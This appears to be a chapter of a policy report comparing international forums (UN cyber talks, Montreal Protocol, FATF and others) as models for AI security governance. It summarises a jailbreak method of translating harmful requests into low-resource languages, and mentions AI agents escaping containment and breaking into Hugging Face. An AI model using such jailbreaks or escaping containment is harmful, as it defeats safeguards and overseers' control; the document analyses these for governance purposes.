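The UN's cyber talks are the closest comparison with the choice over AI, because the UN has used both small and open groups for them. Russia proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 1998. From 2004, the UN convened six groups of governmental experts, each from 15 to 25 countries that always included the five permanent members of the Security Council. The groups met in private and decided by consensus, but they included rival countries, so they were not especially trusted forums.

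| Year the group finished | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (talks began in 2004) | 15 states | No agreed report |
| 2010 | 15 states | Short report recommending talks on norms and ways to build confidence |
| 2013 | 15 states | International law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace |
| 2015 | 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour |
| 2017 | 25 states | No agreed report |
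| 2021 | 25 states | Detailed guidance on the norms |
| 2021 | Open to all UN members | Endorsed the earlier norms and recommended further talks |
| 2025 | Open to all UN members | Agreement on a permanent mechanism |

Size explains little about which groups succeeded. One group of 15 failed, but the next two groups of that size succeeded. One group of 25 also failed, and a later one succeeded. The 2017 talks broke down over how international law applies to cyber operations, including when a state may defend itself by force. Cuba objected that language on these points would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield.

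After that failure, the General Assembly voted in 2018 to run both formats at the same time. Russia's proposal for a group open to every state passed 119 to 46, and the American proposal for another expert group passed 138 to 12. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026) reports that running two processes stretched the staff of smaller countries and risked producing inconsistent results. Both groups reached consensus in 2021.

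The open group's success shows that all UN members can agree on a security text, but the expert groups had already drafted the norms, and the 2015 group had needed the consent of only twenty governments. The open group then gave the norms the approval of many countries that had not taken part in the expert groups. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty before other countries joined, but the countries that later approved the cyber norms could not obtain binding promises in return.

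A second open group, from 2021 to 2025, spent much of its time on procedure. It could not adopt a programme of work at its first meetings because governments disagreed about whether companies and civil society groups could take part. In 2022 the General Assembly again adopted two competing resolutions, this time on what should replace the group. Members eventually agreed on one permanent body, the Global Mechanism. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* (2025) notes that they also created a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident, with a standard template for messages. An AI forum could set up a similar directory without anyone sharing secrets.

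The Global Mechanism, where any member can block a decision, has made a slow start. A preparatory meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the mechanism's two working groups (Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* (2026)). At the first full session in July, members adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 but still disagreed on who would lead the groups. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while other states want to carry out the existing norms first.

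EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) argues that the earlier groups reached agreement because their mandates were about to expire, a pressure that a permanent body lacks. The mechanism's members will review its work every five years, but a review that far ahead may not create the same urgency. Critics of the AI summits want continuity, and this case suggests that a standing forum would also need deadlines.

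The mechanism is also less open than its membership suggests. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Any single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded applicants run networks or respond to attacks, so the diplomats lost expertise they do not have themselves. The same problem would be worse in AI, where the developers know most about the models.

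States may agree on norms without obeying them. Under one norm from 2015, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack. Russia, one of the twenty states that wrote the norm, denies responsibility. The United States has since accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power and water networks to prepare for a conflict, an accusation China denies.

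Meyer (2026) concludes in *Global Cyber Security* that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to agree on norms. Existing norms may have prevented some attacks, though nobody can count the operations governments decided against. They also give victims an agreed standard to cite. But no UN body decides who carried out an attack, and a state that breaks a norm faces no automatic penalty. The FATF's recommendations are not legally binding either, but a country that ignores them faces consequences.

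### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which any state could join. At first it only required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

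Staying out of the treaty would have been tempting, as it was for the reluctant fifth state in Gilligan's pollution example, because outsiders would still have benefited from the members' cuts. The treaty countered this by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer outside the treaty would lose more customers each time another country joined.

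An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead countries to join. Suppose replacing CFCs costs a country 10, and staying outside costs it 0.5 in lost trade for each member. With 12 members, staying out costs only 6, so the country stays out. Once there are more than 20 members, staying out costs more than 10, so joining is cheaper. If members also pay 6 of the 10, joining is cheaper once there are more than 8 members. The example shows why penalties and payments work better together than either does alone.

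The payments were important to China and India, whose use of refrigerators was growing quickly. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither country signed it. In London in 1990, members created a fund to cover the additional costs of switching to safer chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and industrialised countries have the same number of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the recipients help decide how to spend the money.

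Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. Their findings helped persuade members to tighten the rules, from halving production of the main CFCs to ending it in rich countries by 1996. If members cannot reach consensus on a faster schedule for chemicals already under the treaty, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrialised countries can impose it on all members. This avoids the veto that limits the AI summits and the UN's cyber mechanism.

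Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Countries have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The treaty became stricter as it gained members, which is strong evidence against the claim that an agreement with wide membership must have weak commitments.

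The Montreal Protocol also passed a difficult test of compliance. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

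AI lacks several of these advantages. Countries can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, but a stolen or badly controlled model leaves no such trace. Industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a tolerable cost, and the largest producer, DuPont of the United States, expected to sell the replacements. A developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have no equally profitable substitute. When the treaty began, there were also only a few important CFC producers, most of them in the United States and Europe, so the first members could do a great deal on their own. Frontier AI has few leading developers too, but they are divided between two rival powers.

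### How the precedents compare

The table sets these bodies beside the nuclear and arms-control ones.

| Body | Founders | Present members | How it widened | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States and Soviet Union, through an 18-nation committee | About 190 states | Concessions to states without the bomb | International inspections, with cases referred to the UN Security Council | Few new nuclear powers, but little disarmament |
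| Zangger Committee | 15 supplier states | 39 | Admitted more exporters | National export laws | Export list still in use after fifty years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 governments | 48 | Unanimous admission of new members | National export laws | Stricter exports after 1992, with an exception for India |
| Nuclear Security Summits | 47 countries, at American invitation | None (ended in 2016) | Invitations and optional joint pledges | Leaders reported to one another | Over 3.8 tons of material removed or secured |
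| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 states | 42 | Unanimous admission of new members | National export laws | Shared control lists, with updates held up by Russia |
| Basel Committee | Central banks of the Group of Ten | 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions | Outsiders copied its rules, and some joined later | National law, market pressure and peer review | Near-global capital rules that failed to prevent the 2007–09 crisis |
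| Financial Action Task Force | 16 members | About 40, and over 200 jurisdictions in its network | Regional bodies and public listing | Peer evaluation and wary banks | Laws almost everywhere, but weak results in many countries |
| UN cyber talks | 15 states in the first expert group | All UN members | General Assembly votes | None | Agreed norms that states are accused of breaking |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries and the European Economic Community | 198 parties | Trade limits, extra time and a fund | Trade measures, reporting and atmospheric measurements | About 99 percent of controlled substances phased out |

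Many small groups on this list wrote rules that spread, but the list is a poor guide to how often small groups succeed. Historians write about organisations that lasted, and governments looking for a model for AI tend to pick famous ones. Clubs that met for a few years and achieved nothing leave little to study.

Small bodies can seem much more effective than they are if researchers study successes more often than failures. Suppose governments had started 40 small bodies and 10 had succeeded, a success rate of 25 percent. If researchers studied nine of the successes but only three of the failures, they would find a success rate of 75 percent.

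Failed clubs are easy to find. In 1995 the members of the OECD, then a group of fewer than thirty mostly rich countries, began negotiating a treaty on foreign investment, which they planned to open to others later. France withdrew in 1998 amid public protests, and the talks collapsed. In 2005 the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia announced a partnership on clean energy and climate, and Canada joined two years later. The partnership included the largest polluters and set no binding targets, which should have made agreement easy, but its members wound it up in 2011 without any clear effect on emissions.

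The same caution applies to the Montreal Protocol. People cite it so often partly because few other environmental treaties have done as well, and most of the others were also open to every state.

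## What is lost when most countries are left out?

Most of the small groups whose rules spread could offer or withhold something outsiders wanted, such as business with New York's banks. An AI security forum without that advantage would lose legitimacy and effectiveness by leaving most countries out. People exposed to the risks, even in countries with no AI industry, would have no say in how governments control those risks. Attackers could also keep working from countries that had never accepted the rules, though this matters mainly for countries with data centres that attackers could use.

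### Who should have a say?

Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. An AI security forum would decide how much risk is tolerable, whom to warn about a dangerous model and how long to keep a software flaw secret. These decisions would also affect people in non-member countries.

One country's security decisions can harm people in countries that had no say in them. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked files on computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. It exploited a flaw in Windows with a tool that, according to Microsoft, hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency. The US government had kept the flaw secret for its own use, and patients in countries it had not consulted suffered when others learned of it. Members of a trusted forum would have to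 make similar decisions together.

This does not entitle every country to vote on every decision. If an AI agent has escaped, officials cannot wait for 193 governments to reply. Giving each state a seat is also a rough way of representing people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, and some governments do not answer to their own citizens.

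Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that an international body can be legitimate without being a worldwide democracy. They ask whether it respects basic rights, does more good than the available alternatives, follows its own stated procedures, and lets outsiders learn enough to judge and challenge it. A closed AI forum could meet these conditions, but its secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to judge.

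### What outsiders can undo

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett studies global public goods, which benefit every country once someone provides them. He distinguishes them partly by how countries' efforts combine.

| What the result depends on | Example outside AI | Example in AI security | Is a small club enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a way to stop models from helping people make biological weapons | Yes, if it shares the method |
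| The combined effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Collecting incident reports to spot a new kind of failure | Partly |
| The weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | Denying attackers a place to run dangerous agents | No, if outsiders leave gaps |

A club is well suited to tasks whose outcome depends on the most capable team. If the British institute finds a flaw in common banking software and the manufacturer fixes it, a bank in Peru gains as much as one in London, although Peru did none of the work. But the bank in Peru still has to install the fix, and a discovery often protects people only if the least prepared organisations use it. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, and most of the victims were organisations that had not installed it.

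When security depends on combined effort, each additional country helps a little. Suppose a new type of failure causes 20 incidents a year worldwide, and analysts need five reports to recognise the pattern. A club that receives reports of 40 percent of incidents gets eight a year, so it would need about seven and a half months, while a forum that receives reports of 80 percent would need less than four.

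A club of countries struggles most when everyone's security depends on the least protected country. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so vaccinators had to keep going until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Similarly, an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model needs only one country to operate from where nobody will interfere.

Suppose ten countries form a club and none of them is such a haven, while each of the other 183 UN members has a 1 percent chance of being one this year. The chance that at least one of the 183 is a haven is 1 − 0.99¹⁸³, or about 84 percent. If help with policing and security lowered each country's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one haven would be about 17 percent.

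These inputs are invented, and they exaggerate the case for including everybody. Running thousands of capable agents at once takes a data centre, and far fewer than the 183 countries outside the forum have suitable ones. With 20 possible hosts, the chance of a haven would be 18 percent even without any help. The example also assumes that help works, but a government may attend every meeting and still have nobody who can investigate a suspicious customer at a data centre.

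Some countries might refuse the rules in order to attract AI companies. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands for similar reasons, partly because costs are low and the rules have often been lighter. Governments have responded by inspecting foreign ships when they enter port. A club of countries could likewise bar companies from selling models in its markets unless they followed its rules. This would work better on companies that want customers than on criminals, who can attack over the internet without selling anything in those markets.

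### What middle-sized countries have asked for

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", issued on 21 September 2026, is the clearest statement of what countries outside the leading AI powers want. Its text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
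- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a call for an international body to oversee AI development. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

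The list of supporters grew quickly. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), listed 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed 21 countries and the Commission. Nine more countries followed, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the next steps, Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported, although some may not have signed.

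The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, as Hindustan Times noted. So were India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no country from Latin America or the Caribbean signed. The first 20 countries are home to less than a tenth of the world's people. The signatories called for wider participation, but they could not claim to represent everyone left out.

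Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, used the effectiveness argument to explain why his country had signed. He wrote that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. At the October meeting, he suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports securely. The scheme would include near misses, the kind of event aviation authorities study to prevent crashes.

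Such a pilot could start without Washington or Beijing, because organisations that use frontier models see failures too. If an American model used by a bank in Singapore tried to move money without permission, the bank could report it. The pilot would miss failures inside American and Chinese laboratories, where the most dangerous models first appear.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the call misidentifies the problem. He said governments are losing control of the companies, which could carry on for years while diplomats negotiated a worldwide agreement. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is probably right that this would be faster. But it would leave the decision to the EU and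 the United States, and if either chose not to act, the government of a country like Kenya or Singapore could do little about it.

Several countries also want to depend less on tests run by others. Before an EU leaders' meeting on AI, Finland and Estonia asked for a European plan for serious incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary proposed national contact points for when a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

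A more ambitious proposal is for middle-sized economies to build frontier models together. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) backed a paper by Bengio and several research groups, which warns that countries without their own models or enough computing power face a choice between "dependence and weakness". The warning became more persuasive a year later, when Britain lost early access to American models. But the plan would also create another frontier developer that would have to protect its model weights and contain its agents.

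### The UN's dialogue and its scientists

The UN created two bodies on AI in 2025. Its Scientific Panel, made up of 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines, assesses the evidence. Governments discuss how to respond in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, describes the two as parts of one design.

The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue met. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time governments have the evidence they need, they may have missed the chance to use it. The panel cannot solve this alone, because developers and a few national institutes hold much of the newest evidence. Finlay proposes linking the panel to the network of institutes, and Guterres has invited experts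 from frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute.

The Dialogue's first session took place over two days in Geneva, after months of consultations on several continents. On 8 September, the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released an 18-page summary of the session, which does not commit any government to anything. They identified areas of broad agreement among governments and remaining gaps, and protecting children from AI was a recurring theme.

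In their summary, the co-chairs argued that governing AI is too big a job for any one country or company, and that the UN is well placed to bring them together. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) agrees that the UN can convene all countries on formally equal terms, which gives it legitimacy. But it finds that including everyone is also the greatest difficulty, because so many governments struggle to agree on more than the minimum they can all accept. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly's 80th session, likewise called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

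At the second session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, the new co-chairs have the harder task of working towards common understandings on the priorities for international governance. Two days are too short to negotiate these from scratch, so officials will have to do most of the work beforehand. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would be a realistic goal, since governments could agree on one without revealing secrets or creating a new institution. The UN has scheduled no later session, so a second general summary would give governments little reason to continue.

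A universal body does not have to decide by consensus. Finlay cites as one precedent the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that governments agreed to create in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national flying rules. Its 193 members elect a council of 36, which adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. No single member can stop the rest from raising a standard, though a member that declines to apply it must tell the others how its practice differs.

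Aviation had an advantage that AI security lacks, because airlines want to land abroad and foreign authorities can turn them away. Even so, the agency shows that a universal body can let a smaller group write detailed rules, and that members outside the group can accept this if they choose who is in it.

### Capture and shared blind spots

Capture occurs when a body that should restrain an industry comes to serve it, and it can happen without bribery. Developers usually give AI institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, so an institute that publishes a harsh finding may get less access next time. This gives its staff a reason to soften their language. Many of them have also worked for developers or hope to. In a closed forum, outsiders cannot see this happening and object.

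Bank regulation is a cautionary example. Ranjit Lall, in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), argues that large international banks won wider use of their own risk models in the Basel Committee's 2004 rules because their industry association reached the regulators before smaller banks and developing countries were properly involved.

The first supporters of the Paris Call of November 2026 included 10 companies, among them the Canadian developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Shortly before, Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports. A government that has invested in a developer stands to lose money from rules that hurt that developer. However, the investment does not show that Cohere influenced the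 text, and governments need developers to sign if they want developers to change their behaviour.

Broad participation does not prevent capture either. During the UN's July meetings in Geneva, its telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission. Stokel-Walker reports that its 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Critics protested in an open letter that states and companies alone should not shape AI governance. The commission works on access and digital divides and cannot make rules, so the danger to security is limited.

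Technical standards may matter more, because whoever writes a test influences what counts as safe. Any ITU member can help write the standards, but the work takes time and engineers, and a small country may have nobody to send. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's new effort to build a shared system for evaluating models, while Western executives have paid much less attention, according to a Broadcom strategist who chairs an ITU study group.

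Shared blind spots can mislead a forum even if all its members are honest. Institutes that hire from the same universities and use the same benchmarks will tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of five institutes has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. But if half of that 30 percent comes from a flaw in a method they all use, the chance that all five miss it rises to about 15 percent.

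Adding a sixth institute with the same method would leave the figure at about 15 percent. A less skilled institute that misses half of all dangers but uses a different method would cut it to about 7.5 percent. A country with modest expertise can therefore add more to a forum's tests than another strong ally can, if it looks for different things.

When most countries are left out, security tests can miss weaknesses in the languages and payment systems their people use. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues used machine translation to put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried each request in several of these languages, 79 percent of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one, compared with under 1 percent in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the weakness was easy to find once somebody looked outside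 the languages that developers tested most. Similarly, a fraud test built around bank cards could miss attacks on the mobile money accounts that most Kenyan adults use.

Campaigners and aid workers may notice such failures before officials do. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the open letter to the ITU, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI.

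### What a closed forum could offer outsiders

A forum can keep its evidence secret and still publish its reasons. If members decided that a model had crossed a danger threshold, they could within a month announce the threshold, the type of test, the result and any dissent, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This would let outsiders challenge the reasoning and make favours to companies harder to hide. Outsiders could not check the secret evidence, so the forum would also need an independent reviewer with full access, whom non-members could help choose.

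Observer seats would let outsiders object before members decide. The Arctic Council, where eight governments decide by consensus, has 13 observer states, including China and India. It also gives six organisations of Indigenous peoples a permanent place and the right to full consultation, because their members live with the results. An AI forum could admit observers to debates about definitions and standards but exclude them when members discuss an unfixed flaw. This would protect the most sensitive secrets, but observers would have no influence over how members used them.

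Excluded countries have a stronger complaint if nobody tells them how to get in. The forum could publish entry criteria, such as having a law that protects shared secrets, a duty on companies to report incidents, and an office that answers warnings at any hour. An independent panel could judge applications, so that no member could keep a rival out for unrelated reasons. Even criteria that sound neutral can exclude poor countries in practice. For example, requiring every member to be able to test frontier models would keep out most of the world.

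Regional bodies could extend the rules to countries that do not join, as they do for the Financial Action Task Force. The African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could run a shared incident desk, so that a small country would not need its own experts on call at all times. Regional bodies also know local languages and payment systems, which would help them notice problems that the forum's members might miss. But if they only apply rules others wrote, the complaint about legitimacy would remain, so they would need votes on at least the standards they have to enforce.

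Help with testing capacity answers more of the objections than any other offer, because a country that can run its own tests can protect itself, question the forum's findings and eventually meet its entry criteria. Britain and Norway took a small step on 12 November 2026, when their ministers agreed to explore sharing good practice on AI security and testing between the British institute and its Norwegian counterpart, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway is a rich ally that could pay for this itself, so similar agreements with countries that cannot would bring greater gains. Members would also have selfish reasons to pay for them. The smallpox campaign, for example, cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors, and once the disease was gone, rich countries no longer had to vaccinate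 their own children against it.

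## Which venue should do which task?

No single venue suits all six security tasks. A trusted forum can exchange secrets and respond within hours, a broad summit can set a deadline that leaders notice, and a universal forum can reach countries that attackers might use or harm. Several proposals combine these venues, and they differ mainly in who would belong and how much power members would give up. A new forum would not by itself solve a problem exposed by two incidents in 2026, because a forum can only pass on what a developer has told somebody.

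### A summit with two tracks

Velasco and colleagues, a group of thirty led from the University of Oxford, published the most detailed plan for improving the summits on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris meeting. The group included Chinese researchers and an employee of Google DeepMind. Henry de Zoete, one of the main contributors, had led the British government's approach to AI, including the Bletchley Park summit and the creation of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Not all members of the group endorsed every recommendation.

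One proposal would split the summit into two tracks. A core track would cover advanced AI, including cross-border risks and ways to make national rules compatible. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent or regulations, and the group would review these criteria periodically. Leading companies would also take part, as observers if governments wanted to limit membership to states. Any political declaration would focus on this track. A second track would bring in many more countries to discuss how AI can serve the public, and the host would set its agenda.

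A small permanent team would work from one summit to the next alongside staff from the host country. Velasco and colleagues decided against a fully independent secretariat for now, because it would be expensive and take long negotiations to create. Its location could also deter some countries. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, so it might not trust a secretariat based there.

The previous, current and next hosts would agree on a multi-year plan, much as three successive presidencies of the EU's Council share an 18-month programme. Each host would still make the final decisions about what its own summit produced. Between the yearly summits, ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet to review the science and check whether governments and companies had kept their promises. The early summits took place roughly every six months, which left little time to carry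 out one set of promises before negotiating another.

This plan would probably have kept work on the Seoul risk thresholds going, but its hosting rules would cause problems. Only core-track members could host or choose hosts, and the tentative list of sixteen has no members from Africa or Latin America, so hosting would rotate between regions but never reach those two. Switzerland is not on the list either, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit, although Velasco and colleagues favour neutral venues.

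The core track would also be a poor place to share secrets, because it would include both the United States and China and the plan has no rules for handling sensitive information. A group that meets twice a year could define an AI incident or set a danger threshold, but it could not help much during an attack.

The New Delhi summit a year later matched some of this advice. There is no evidence that the Indian organisers used the plan, so the similarities may be coincidental.

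| Element | Recommendation in February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A core track on advanced AI and a wider track on its benefits | Wide participation, with no core group working on severe risks |
| Declaration | Concentrate on advanced AI | Seven themes, mostly about access and benefits |
| Staff | A small team that stays on between summits | No permanent team |
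| Agenda | Three hosts share a plan for several years | India set its own themes, although it had co-chaired the Paris summit |
| Hosting | Choose hosts two years ahead and rotate between regions | The summit moved from Europe to Asia, with a year's notice |
| Meetings | Yearly, with a technical meeting in between | A year after Paris. The institutes' network met twice in between, as a separate body without China |

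The New Delhi summit followed the plan on timing and location but not on security. In effect, the second track became the whole summit. India had worked with France on the Paris summit before hosting its own, so there was some continuity, but neither summit gave much attention to security. If three successive hosts agree to set security aside, a common plan will only help them do so more consistently.

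### A stability board for technology

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposes several new institutions instead of one improved summit. Ian Bremmer runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman ran the AI developer Inflection AI at the time. A summary by Bremmer's media company, GZERO Media, describes three bodies. The first would give governments scientific advice, as the UN's climate panel does. The second would use monitoring and verification methods from arms control to prevent an all-out race between countries such as the United States and China. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would manage the disruption that AI causes. The UN's Scientific Panel now does something close to the first body's job, but nobody has created the other two bodies.

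The third was modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 established in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. They look for dangers to the whole financial system, coordinate with standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee, and recommend changes, which each country then makes through its own laws.

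Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) argues that such bodies work largely outside ordinary politics because everyone agrees that financial stability is too important to neglect. AI security does not yet have that status. A banking panic in one large country soon costs the others money, whereas many officials in Washington and Beijing see a lead in AI as an advantage worth protecting.

Canada revived the idea in September 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with other G7 governments on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the body would evaluate models before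 their release. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the need had become more urgent. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) notes that he did not say whether anyone had agreed to set it up.

Evaluating models before release goes well beyond the work of the Financial Stability Board, which leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. It would also require early access to American models, and Washington interrupted even Britain's access in September. A board that began by monitoring risks and making recommendations would need less from the United States, and could take on testing later if members came to trust it.

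Countries would need to be careful about the role they give developers on such a board. Eurasia Group's version brings private actors together with regulators. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, said in September that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and then "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reported. He was criticising a request to relax American competition law so that companies could work together on safety. A board that gave today's largest developers permanent seats would also risk letting them shut out competitors.

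The Financial Stability Board has itself taken up AI. *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) describes a letter that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, sent to G20 finance ministers and central bankers in August. He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and that the danger was greater because financial firms rely on the same few suppliers. He added that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models. An existing standing forum with American and Chinese members can therefore raise an AI security problem without waiting for a new institution. But its authority is limited to finance. A central bank can tell banks to prepare for attacks by AI agents but has no power to make developers contain those agents.

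### Containment standards and an incident registry

On 13 October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries published an open letter with a narrower proposal. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely at once, starting with air gapping, which means isolating them from the internet and other outside networks.
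- An international body should write standards for other methods of containment that allow models more outside access, and keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

Air gapping can only be a stopgap, because many customers want agents that use the internet. The proposed body would decide what a developer must do before reconnecting a model, and it would have to revise those standards often. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that computer security will need years of work before it can contain models robustly, while the models' capabilities advance much faster. This is a good reason to give the job to permanent technical staff instead of a yearly summit.

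Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him. They called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's diagnosis supports the proposal, perhaps more than he intends, because common standards are good at preventing ordinary engineering mistakes.

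The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may be enough for models on sale in Europe, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

The conflict between a public registry and the need for secrecy is mostly about timing. The body could receive a report in confidence, warn the people who can fix the problem, and publish an account once they have fixed it. Getting developers to report at all is harder. An international body cannot fine an American company unless American law gives it, or another authority, the power to do so.

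An earlier group of scientists proposed that each country first create an authority to respond to AI incidents, that these authorities then cooperate, and that a new international body follow in the long term (Fortune, 2024). That order may be right, because national authorities could compel their own companies to report incidents, giving an international registry incidents to record. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that Solomon's proposal also includes incident reporting, so Canada's board might eventually house the registry.

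### Preparing before the emergency

In March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, Chatham House advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might make agreement possible. Its researchers doubted that better summits could overcome the rivalry between the United States and China. They studied three past crises to see why some had led to lasting rules.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to international reforms because it hurt all the major powers, experts largely agreed on what had gone wrong, and institutions with authority already existed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led to reforms within Britain, where the new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to coordinate the response. It changed little internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. Covid-19 killed far more people, but governments argued over its origin, competed for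 vaccines and had given the World Health Organization no power to enforce anything.

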